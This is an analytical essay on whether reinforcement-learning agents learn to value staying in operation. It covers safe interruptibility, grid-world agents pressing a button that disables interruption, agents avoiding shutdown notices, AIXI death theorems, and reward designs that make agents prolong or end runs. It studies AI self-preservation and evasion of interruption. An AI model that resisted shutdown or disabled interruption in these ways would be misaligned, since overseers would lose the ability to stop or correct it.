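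Animals sometimes treat different cues as one. In *acquired equivalence*, cues that precede the same reward come to share a representation, so what the animal learns about one affects its response to another. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that this might explain another of Qian and colleagues' results, in which mice kept licking in response to the original smell if a different smell signaled the extra water. The mice may have kept a general association between smells and water. The two explanations remain in dispute. Still, chargers and budget extensions precede the same rewards for an agent, so it might learn to treat them alike.

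There is also some evidence from artificial networks. Qian and colleagues used only the temporal-difference error to train small neural networks on the same sequences of smells and water that the mice had received. Although nobody programmed in the stages of the task, the researchers could identify the stage of a trial from the networks' internal states, including the wait before another reward was possible. Larger networks generally developed better representations of these stages. Time remaining also helps to predict reward, so the same kind of training could lead a network to keep track of it. The networks had at most about 50 units and no shutdown to learn about, so the result shows only that such training can produce a hidden variable of roughly the right kind.

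A general estimate lets value spread to running as a whole, but it could also make an outdated value easier to correct. The agent that could work or idle needed 230 steps to stop because it had to correct two separate values. If it had stored a single value for continuing to run, each unrewarded step would have corrected the estimate for both options at once.

It is also unclear whether the common feature would be the agent's own running. In the robot's experience, its own running and the mail getting through always occur together. Valuing the mail getting through would not make the robot object to a second robot taking over the round, but valuing its own running might. The rewards could favour one over the other only if training separated the two, which never happens with a single robot on a single round.

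### Avoiding the notice

An agent can learn to avoid shutdown notices without valuing its continued operation. Suppose the working agent rarely receives a notice, and each one means that the run will end after one more step. Its ordinary state is worth close to 10, and the state with the notice is worth 1. When a notice arrives, the error is about 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 10, or −8.1, which makes the agent less likely to repeat whatever it just did, such as opening its messages. Leaving its messages closed would keep it from seeing a notice but would not prevent the shutdown.

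Rescorla mentions a similar reaction in rats. They keep still if a tone signals a shock, but if the signal is a prod in the cage, they try to cover it with whatever material they can find. The burying alone doesn't show whether a rat has come to dislike the prod or is trying to prevent the shock. A program that deletes a shutdown notice is just as hard to interpret.

The two motives lead to different behaviour when a notice is not followed by a shutdown, or when a shutdown comes without warning. A robot that merely avoids notices would steer clear of one even if it knew it was part of a drill, whereas a robot that valued running would ignore it. If a technician came unannounced to switch them off, only the robot that valued running would roll away.

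## How training set-ups make agents prolong or end their runs

Simpler programs found ways to keep a run going long before language models resisted shutdown scripts. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* mentions a 2013 program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Such behaviour usually arises because the designers set up the rewards, endings or time limits in a way that made going on worth more than stopping, not because the agent has a stored value attached to running. Other set-ups make agents end their runs as fast as they can.

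### Why zero is not neutral

Whether the end state's value of 0 is good or bad depends on what the agent could get by continuing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that if shutdown brings a total reward of 0, an agent can do better by preventing shutdown when it expects more than 0 from continuing, and by causing it when it expects less.

Suppose the office gives the mail robot a score of 0.8 for each step it works and 0.2 for each step it idles. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever is worth 8 and idling forever is worth 2. A stricter manager then subtracts 1 from every score.

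| | Work | Idle | Accept the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Every score lowered by 1 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| End state also lowered by 1 per step | −2 | −8 | −10 |

Working still scores 6 more than idling, but the robot now scores highest by letting the technician switch it off. The original ranking returns only if the manager also deducts 1 for every step after the robot has been switched off.

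Like a constant added to every stored value, a constant added to every reward makes no difference to an agent's choices unless a run can end. Longer runs then collect it more often. Let *c* be the constant, and let the robot receive nothing once it is off. Its objective then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t+c)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_t\right]+c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

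The first part is the objective of Altman's task agent, and the second is *c* times the objective of the survival agent. A designer who adds a small bonus to every step therefore adds some of the survival agent's goal to the task, even if unintentionally, while a small penalty subtracts some of it. Designers often use either one on purpose. Simulated walking robots commonly get a bonus for each step they stay upright, and the agents in Leike and colleagues' grid worlds lose 1 point per step to make them hurry.

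A bonus for continuing to run makes survival an end in itself under the reward function. But the designer added the bonus, so this end did not develop from a stored value.

### An ideal agent that seeks or avoids death

Greater intelligence would not remove the effect. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this for AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run it. They define "death" as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions.

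AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that can add up to less than 1. If it gives a probability of 0.7 to seeing a corridor and 0.2 to seeing a door, the missing 0.1 can stand for the chance that it will see nothing because it has died. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent that maximises reward treats this missing probability exactly like the chance of entering a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody set a reward for death.

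Two theorems apply to a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is ever negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has a value above 0. If every reward is negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available. Both results hold because death has a value of 0, which is less than any positive total and more than any negative one. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

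The agent in the first theorem may be avoiding death only as a means to further reward. If all its remaining rewards were 0, it would be indifferent to whether it continued, like the task agent with an empty bag. But a robot that gets at least 0.2 whatever it does always has a reason to continue, because the guaranteed 0.2 is in effect a reward for running.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the second theorem as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it was capable enough, perhaps before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a hazard, and that it would be hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to end itself.

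They also studied AIXI when it has to learn about its environment. It can never observe its own death, so every risk it survives makes the world look safer. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to two environments, a safe one and one where each step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of 26 per cent, and after 50 steps only 0.5 per cent, even if the danger is real. It would then take fewer precautions, though it had no less to lose. An agent that always keeps away from a cliff edge never gets this false reassurance, so it goes on believing that the edge may be deadly, much as the monkey that always presses its button never learns whether the bitter drink would still come.

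### Imitators that will not finish

Somebody chose the mail robot's scores. In imitation learning, a program works out the rewards from examples of expert behaviour, and the formula it uses can make them positive or negative by accident.

A common way to train an agent to imitate an expert is to train two networks against each other. One, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability *D* that the expert made a given move. The other, the agent, gets a higher reward the more its moves look like the expert's. One popular formula for the reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, used a three-state example to show how this reward can make an agent avoid finishing.

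The expert goes from a first room to a second and then to the goal, which ends the run. A dawdling agent goes from the first room to the second, back to the first, to the second again and only then to the goal. The move from the first room to the second makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the dawdler's, so the discriminator can't tell whose it is, and *D* is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the dawdler's, so *D* is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so for that move *D* is 0. With base-10 logarithms, which Kostrikov and colleagues' figures use, the three rewards are 0.3, 0.477 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are:

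- expert's route: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77
- dawdler's route: 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The worse imitation of the expert earns more reward. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for the first move were below 0.01, about a thirtieth of its actual value. At the same rewards, going back and forth forever would earn about 15. Using natural logarithms would multiply every figure by 2.3 and leave the order unchanged.

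The dawdler still prolongs its run only as a means of repeating a move that the discriminator scores highly, and it gets no reward for stepping back. But Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an agent that was rewarded only for continuing its run. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls into a bad position, and replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every input. Every step then earned the same positive reward, which is the survival agent's objective multiplied by a constant. With no expert examples, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's moves directly. Good results on such a task are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate anyone.

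Another common formula, log *D*, has the opposite problem. It is never positive, so each step lowers the agent's total reward and the agent gains by ending the run early.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that the end state is worth 0. They give the discriminator an input that marks when a run is over, and let it learn a reward for the end state as it does for any other state. The learner then counts that reward for every step after the end, as if the agent had stayed there. If the end state in the example also earned 0.3 per step, the expert's route would total about 30.2 and the dawdler's 29.9, because the expert arrives two steps sooner. Going back and forth forever would still total only 15.

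The repair was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. An agent using the never-negative formula failed completely without the repair, despite having 600 human demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them once the repair was added. The agent's reluctance to finish had depended on how the learner counted the end of a run, and it went away when the counting changed.

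The repair works less well if a run can end in more than one way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared four kinds of reward in five small grid worlds. In the first two, a run could end early only at the goal. In the other three, it could also end in failure, for example if the agent opened the wrong door or touched lava. The table gives the percentage of 60 test runs in which the agent completed the task.

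| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Find the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid the lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never positive | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Positive or negative | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents whose rewards were never negative kept going until the time limit in every world. Agents with the learned end-state reward did worst when they had to find one red door among four. Jena and colleagues think this is because every ending leads to the same end state, so the agent can collect the reward for finishing after opening any door. Their version of the repair used a different learning algorithm, which may have made it look worse than the original.

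The most successful formula, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), gives a positive reward for expert-like moves and a negative one for the rest, so stepping back cancels the gain from stepping forward. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's moves from an expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its runs early. This is most harmful in tasks like Hopper, where the aim is to keep going, and Jena and colleagues tested only tasks that the agent was supposed to finish.

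*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for detecting both biases. In each, the agent can move between two states until the run ends after ten steps, or go to a third state that ends it early. In one test every step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should keep going. In the other every step gives a reward of −1, so it should end the run early. A biased learner does well on one test and badly on the other.

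In a test of three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert when each step earned a reward of 1 and did worse than random when each step earned −1. The third did the reverse. Programmers working from the same published method had therefore produced some agents that tended to prolong a run and others that tended to end it.

Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. All the clips were the same length and every step had the same reward, so no clip was better than another. The comparisons therefore taught the program nothing, and it kept the random reward it had started with. The agent matched the expert in some training runs and did no better than random in others. Anyone who saw only one of these agents might have thought it had a firm preference about continuing, but that preference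 came from the random starting reward.

### Time limits

Many training runs end only because researchers stop them after a fixed number of steps. The value an agent learns for continuing can differ greatly depending on whether its learning algorithm treats this limit as termination (a real ending) or truncation (a cut-off).

Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step, with a limit of ten steps and a discount factor of 0.9. If the learner counts the limit as truncation, continuing has a value of 10, as though the run would never end. If it counts the limit as termination and the agent has no clock, then to the agent each step has a one in ten chance of being the last. The value *V* then satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *V*, which gives about 5.3. If the agent can see a clock, the value falls from 6.5 to 1, as it did when a budget of steps ran down. If an agent without a clock were offered a single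 reward of 6 for stopping, it would therefore refuse under truncation and accept under termination, although its past runs and rewards were the same.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested these differences on Hopper. They trained one agent on runs of only 200 steps and treated the limit as truncation. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another agent had a limit of 300 steps that counted as a real ending, and it could see how much time was left. It hopped efficiently, then threw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance.

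In the second agent's training, staying upright came before nearly all of its reward, which is how a state acquires a stored value. Yet the agent treated staying upright as a means to reward, and gave up its balance as soon as falling no longer reduced that reward. It could do this because it had a clock and had experienced many endings, so it had learned a separate value for being upright with no time left.

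A third agent had no clock and did not discount later rewards. It learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive. That bonus made survival an end in this case, though only as one part of the task.

At the time, the standard versions of these tasks presented time limits to the learner as ordinary endings. OpenAI Gym, then the usual software for such experiments, did not clearly separate the two. Its successor, Gymnasium, distinguishes termination from truncation, and Towers and colleagues explain that its default time limit counts as truncation. Training still usually treats termination as an end state with a reward of 0, so the sign of the other rewards matters as much as it did in 2016. A training program can also still mishandle the two signals. It helps to know which endings an agent's training counted as 0 before interpreting its reluctance to stop.

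### Curious agents and game over

Some agents avoid dying in video games even though they get no reward for points or survival. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, rewarding them only for surprise. The agent tried to predict what would happen after each action, and its reward increased with its error.

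In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Rewarding a learner with 1 for each step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score, so a learner that knows when a game has ended can do well without being curious. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal that marks the end of a game. To the learner, losing the last life was then just a change from one screen to another, with more rewards to come in the next game.

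The agents still learned to stay alive. Dying sent them back to the opening screen, which they had seen so often that it held no surprises, whereas a half-broken wall of bricks kept producing new patterns. Survival was a means of avoiding predictable screens. This implies that the agents would have had no reason to avoid dying if each new game had opened on an unfamiliar screen, though Burda and colleagues did not test this.

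In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), much the same team, built an agent that was rewarded for both curiosity and points, with a separate estimate of future reward for each. The estimate for points counted all reward after "game over" as 0. Otherwise the agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and done it again. The estimate for curiosity carried on into the next game. Burda and colleagues compare this to a person who tries a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room, knowing that failure only means replaying the dull opening. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors, agents driven by curiosity alone explored more rooms when their estimate continued past "game over" than when it stopped there.

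Once the agent with both rewards had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began doing dangerous things. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain unfamiliar. In one recorded game, the curiosity reward rose sharply when the agent lost a life.

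The researchers described this behavior without reporting how often it happened. An agent that valued staying alive for its own sake would be expected to do the opposite and stand somewhere safe once no more points were within reach. The comparison with shutdown is limited, however, because the program went on running and learning after every "game over".

### Learning from interruptions

An operator who stops a robot during training may teach it to avoid being stopped. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although the operator wants it to go out.

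Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. The first is to make the interruption take over the robot's choice of action, so that it looks to the learner as if the robot had decided to stop. The second is to use a learning rule that ignores what the robot was forced to do. *Q-learning*, which stores a value for each action in each state, is such a rule:

$$Q(s,a) := Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

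It updates the last action by looking at the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. A similar rule called *Sarsa* uses the action *a′* that the agent really takes next:

$$Q(s,a) := Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the robot earns 0 for going outside. Half the time it then carries in a box and earns 1, and the other half it has to stand still and earns 0. The job then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, which gives 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in to sort boxes.

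Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, provided it keeps trying every action and early interruptions are not frequent enough to stop it from doing so. They proved that Sarsa does not, but that it does with a small change to its learning rule, which then uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take.

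The Q-learning robot has no reason to prevent interruptions because it has learned nothing about them, not because it has come to accept being stopped. The guarantee covers only what these rules learn from experience. A planner that separately worked out what the technician was about to do could still have a reason to get out of the way.

The distinction still matters ten years after the result because PPO, a widely used algorithm that trained the hopping and curious agents described above, is a *policy-gradient* method. Such methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly and usually learn, like Sarsa, from what the agent actually did. Leike and colleagues list them with Sarsa as unsafe to interrupt unless modified, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every such method can be modified easily.

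Leike and colleagues modelled the problem in a small grid world. An agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal, which earns it 50 points and ends the run. It loses 1 point for each step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. One square in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent there until the run ends. The agent can first make a detour to a button that disables this interruption.

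If the direct route took ten steps, an agent taking it would score 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. Pressing the button first would be better if the whole trip took fewer than 80 steps. The designers wanted agents to leave the button alone, and measured this with a second score that the agents couldn't see. They trained one agent with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, and another with A2C, a policy-gradient method. On this problem and the three others with a hidden score, both agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. Q-learning's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the interruption traps the agent in a square rather than just overriding its choice of action.

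An agent that presses the button disables the interruption, reaches the goal and ends its run early. An interrupted agent stays in the run for all 100 steps and loses 1 point on each. Pressing the button therefore shortens the run, even though the agent would seem to be protecting itself from being switched off. An agent that valued running for its own sake would have no reason to press the button and would stay away from the goal.

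## What would make a stored value an end in itself

The fifth premise of the argument from stored value is that an agent values something for its own sake if it still values it after its reasons for doing so are gone. If so, an AI agent could come to value running as an end even if its designer didn't reward it for each step it ran. The best-known human parallel is the miser, who first wants money for what it buys and later wants it for its own sake.

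### The miser and the retired sailor

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. But people associate it with everything it can buy, and some come to want it for itself. Their desire to own money may keep growing even as their desire to spend it fades. Mill thinks people come to love virtue for its own sake in the same way, and he approves of their doing so.

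Mill says that money has become part of the miser's happiness, since merely possessing it makes the miser happy. In reinforcement-learning terms, the miser gets a reward for every day of holding the coins. In his chapter *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that a means to an end is not part of that end, and that Mill had confused what people desire with what is desirable. This objection does not refute Mill's observation about the miser's psychology. Likewise, whether an AI agent pursues continuing to run for its own sake is a separate question from whether continuing to run is worth pursuing.

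In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still crave the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when high standards lose him money. Allport also cited rats that learned a task while hungry and often kept performing it when full.

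Many of these examples have other explanations. The rats may have acted out of habit or, like the rats in Balleine's experiment, may not have learned that food is worth less on a full stomach. The banker may miss the sea air, which would be a new reason for going to sea. The miser may want security. A currency reform that made the coins worthless would help to test this, because a miser who wanted only security would lose interest in them.

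The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means became motives through use, people's most practised skills should be their strongest motives, yet people mostly walk and get dressed for other reasons. Allport replies that only unfinished skills and interests drive people. A learner is eager to master driving, but once driving is automatic, it only serves other motives. Mill likewise notes that people can keep doing something from habit when they no longer want it.

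### Three criteria

These discussions suggest three criteria for saying that an agent has come to value a former means for its own sake.

1. **The valuing survives the loss of the original reasons.** The banker no longer needs a sailor's wages.
2. **It directs new plans.** A banker who craves the sea might buy a boat or move to the coast, which the sailor never did. Allport reports that people with strong artistic interests notice and remember more about art when they scan a newspaper, so an established interest affects behaviour well beyond the situations that produced it.
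3. **It does not fade once it stops paying.** The miser's coins have bought nothing for years and are as attractive as ever.

An experimenter can check the first criterion as soon as the reasons for the value no longer hold, as in outcome devaluation. The third takes longer to check because the agent needs repeated experience without the original reward, as in extinction.

Suppose the office has abolished paper mail, but the mail robot still rolls away from the technician. The table compares three possible causes of this behaviour. An *acquired reward* is an outcome that was once neutral but that the agent itself now values as an end.

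| | Habit | Cached value | Acquired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives the loss of the original reasons | Yes | Yes, until experience corrects it | Yes |
| Directs new plans | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Does not fade once it stops paying | Yes, while the agent keeps repeating the action | No, if the agent keeps learning | Yes |

A robot with a habit of rolling behind the desk when it sees the technician would keep doing so indefinitely, since repetition strengthens a habit whether or not the behavior is rewarded. But if the office announced the robot's shutdown by email instead, the habit would give the robot no reason to respond.

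A stored value can guide a plan that looks only a few steps ahead, which makes it harder to distinguish from an end. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) found signs of this in people playing a three-step choice game. Their choices reflected planning about the second step but stored values about the third. Under time pressure, they used stored values for both. A robot that worked this way could plan a new route to a state whose stored value was out of date. It would stop seeking that state only after enough visits had yielded less reward than the stored value predicted.

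If engineers have frozen the robot's stored values, they never fade, and the third criterion can't distinguish a cached value from an acquired reward.

### A reward for running

The agent that could work or stop shows how much difference an acquired reward would make. Stopping earned 3 and ended the run. Working had earned 1 per step, and after the office cut this to 0, a planner stopped at once and a caching agent stopped after 120 steps. Now suppose that running itself brings the agent a reward of *b* per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, running forever is worth

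$$b+0.9\,b+0.81\,b+\dots=\frac{b}{1-0.9}=10\,b.$$

If *b* is above 0.3, this is more than 3, and the agent never stops. The planner never stops either, even though it takes the cut into account, because its calculation now includes a reward that the cut did not affect.

For the caching agent, which starts with a stored value of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the value after *n* steps is

$$Q_n=10\,b+(10-10\,b)\times0.99^n.$$

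| Reward for running, *b* | Value that running forever would have | Steps before the caching agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 207 |
| 0.29 | 2.9 | 425 |
| 0.4 | 4 | Never |

An agent with a *b* of 0.2 values running for its own sake but still stops, because stopping is worth more. An agent that refuses to stop for 400 steps may also stop later.

More patient agents need a smaller reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, running forever is worth 100*b*, so the agent refuses the 3 whenever *b* is above 0.03.

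The stored value of working was 10 before the cut. If just over 3 per cent of that counted as a reward for each step of running, the original agent would never stop. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't allow this, because it uses only changes in value, which cancel along a path. So the argument works only if some other process turns value into reward or otherwise produces a new end.

### Reward models that confuse means with ends

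Many AI systems get their rewards from a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices what to reward. Suppose a manager compares two short clips of the mail robot, one ending with the robot at the recipient's door and the other with it in the corridor. The robot delivers nothing in either clip, but the manager prefers the first because a delivery is about to follow. The usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. The reward model therefore learns to reward standing at a door for its own sake.

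Marklund and colleagues call this *conflation* of reward and value. Let *r* be the true reward in each state and $V_*$ the state's relative value, which measures how much more or less reward than average lies ahead if the agent follows the best policy. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The positive number *c* and the constant *k* are there because stretching or shifting all the rewards makes no difference to which policy is best in a task that never ends. The degree of conflation, β, is the share of value in the mixture.

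β can provably reach 1. If the manager always compares two single steps from the same state, takes the future into account, and makes enough comparisons to link every state, the reward model learns the value function itself, apart from a constant. If the manager compares longer clips, the reward model learns a mixture of reward and value.

Even a small share can ruin an agent's behaviour. One case is the earlier way-station example with a reward of 20 at the goal and a 0.01 chance of leaving the common state on each step, which makes the average wait 100 steps.

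| | Common state | Way station | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

A full circuit takes 102 steps on average, with a true reward of 0.19 per step and a proxy reward of 0.21. Staying at the way station brings a proxy reward of 1 per step, so the agent again never leaves. The proxy in the table corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and any β above about 0.06 would have the same result.

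Borja Ibarz and colleagues reported something similar in 2018, in an agent trained with a learned reward model. The agent played Montezuma's Revenge by climbing to the top of a ladder and staying there. Climbing the ladder was a step towards getting a key and finishing the level, but the reward model rewarded the agent just for being at the top, for as long as it stayed. Being at the top had therefore become an end in itself in the reward the agent was trained on.

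W. Bradley Knox and colleagues considered a reward model that may avoid the mistake. It scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. The best action always scores 0, so the agent can't gain by lingering in a promising place. But in their tests, agents trained on an imperfect version of these scores did poorly.

Marklund and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how conflating value with reward could affect shutdown. Suppose people ultimately want an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have value, and a reward model that conflates value with reward will reward the agent for taking them. The agent may keep itself running to collect more of that reward. For example, a mail robot might walk most of the way to the cupboard where the technician switches it off, then turn round and start again.

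Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end, but the robot gets credit for approaching shutdown and keeps running only to get more of it. If the reward model stopped giving that credit, the robot would have no reason to stay on. A more direct case would be if a manager preferred clips that ended with the robot still switched on, because more deliveries would follow. The reward model might then reward the robot simply for running. That would make survival an end in the reward function, but the ladder experiment doesn't show this happening. Even if it did, the reward would have come from the manager's estimate of future value, not from a value the agent had stored.

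### Motivation drift

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe *motivation drift*, a change in what an agent prefers, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. They argue that when something reliably predicts reward, people begin to find it rewarding and pursue it. This lets people learn that money is worth having, but it also leads them to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

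If artificial agents learned in this way, continuing to run could become an end for them. But Herd and colleagues argue for this and don't test it experimentally, and the human examples don't show whether a predictor of reward has become an end or has only a cached value. Rigoli's argument about rats has the same gap.

The obvious way to prevent motivation drift is to give the agent fixed goals and make it work out the consequences of its actions afresh each time. Herd and colleagues think this would have serious drawbacks, including the amount of computation it requires. An agent has to choose what to think about as well as what to do, and predicting the results of every line of thought could be impossibly slow. They suggest a compromise in which the agent uses stored values to direct its thinking but plans its actions in full.

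A fixed goal's meaning can also change as the agent learns, a problem called *representation drift*. An agent built to make diamonds might misapply its idea of a diamond after learning about quarks. One built to make people happy might act sensibly at first and later conclude that forcing heroin on them works better.

Herd and colleagues think acquired ends protect people from this. A Christian who helps the poor to obey God may lose their faith and still think helping the poor is worthwhile. They may then justify it with a new moral philosophy or as common decency. This example meets the first criterion only if the person valued helping the poor before finding the new justification, which Herd and colleagues believe is the case.

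If they are right, the process that might make an agent lastingly attached to continuing to run might also make it lastingly attached to helping people or accepting shutdown. Designers who prevented all motivation drift would prevent both. Herd and colleagues do not show survival becoming an end in this way. They do expect an agent that has tampered with its own reward system to protect its existence, but only as a means to further reward.

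### Goals that matched the reward in training

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

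Another of their experiments is closer to the miser's case. Agents moved through mazes collecting keys, each of which could open one chest, and were rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the run trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

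The agents kept collecting keys after this had stopped serving its purpose, and it guided their routes through unfamiliar mazes. Key collecting therefore meets the first criterion and, as far as the agents' behaviour goes, the second. Langosco and colleagues did not let the agents keep learning in the new mazes, so the experiment doesn't test the third. Further training would probably have weakened key collecting, because gathering surplus keys delays the reward from the chests.

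These agents did not necessarily get their goals from stored values. The researchers also tested the CoinRun agent on levels where it could walk through the end wall. Its critic, the part that stores values, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been. But the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, into places that its critic valued less. The actor, which chooses the actions, had evidently learned something different. So a high stored value for continuing to operate would not show that an agent was trying to do so, and an agent might try to continue operating without having stored a high value for it.

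Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that reward them more often. Survival is a plausible proxy because "still running" is a simple goal and an agent achieves it on every step. But a mail robot that tried only to keep running would deliver no letters, and training would change its behaviour. To keep this goal through training, the robot would have to deliver letters as well, as the maze agents collected keys and sometimes opened chests.

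CoinRun offers no evidence that this happens. Reaching the coin ended the run, so in training the agents learned to hurry to the place where their runs ended. They still went there when the coin was somewhere else.

Later work has looked for training methods that prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises the average score. If only one level in a thousand places the coin away from the end of the level, an agent that fails every such level loses about 0.1 per cent of its average score, so training does little to correct it. The other objective minimises the largest *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best one possible. Under this objective, failing even a rare level counts heavily against the agent.

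The paper proves that agents that come close to the best average score can still misgeneralise, while those that come close to the smallest worst-case regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the best policy. To apply this to survival, the training levels would have to include some where the agent does better by stopping, because otherwise an agent that pursues running would have no regret for training to correct.

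Better planning alone would not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent's idea of what is rewarding is biased, a more accurate model of the world may help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Choosing goals by cached value

A cached value can affect which goals an agent plans for, as well as which actions it takes. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of a journalist deciding what to do next. Comparing every possible goal would take far too long, so the journalist picks one that has usually been rewarded, such as getting interviews. The journalist still has to plan how to get them, since interviewing a president is quite different from interviewing a dissident.

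Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested this idea with a game. In a version described by Kool and colleagues, there were four actions, and people could choose between two at a time. Some actions usually led to a blue state and others to a red one, but every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. Suppose someone chose action 1 to reach blue, but landed in green and won money there. A planner would have no reason to change its next choice, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A learner that stored values only for actions would become more likely to repeat action 1.

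People also became more likely to choose action 3, a different action that usually led to blue. The lucky win had apparently raised the stored value of trying to reach blue, even though blue had not caused the win.

Morris (2022) reports in *Habits of thought* that people keep setting a goal that has brought rewards even when they know those rewards are irrelevant to the present situation. However, people chose between familiar sequences of button presses by planning, so not every mental operation picks up a cached value.

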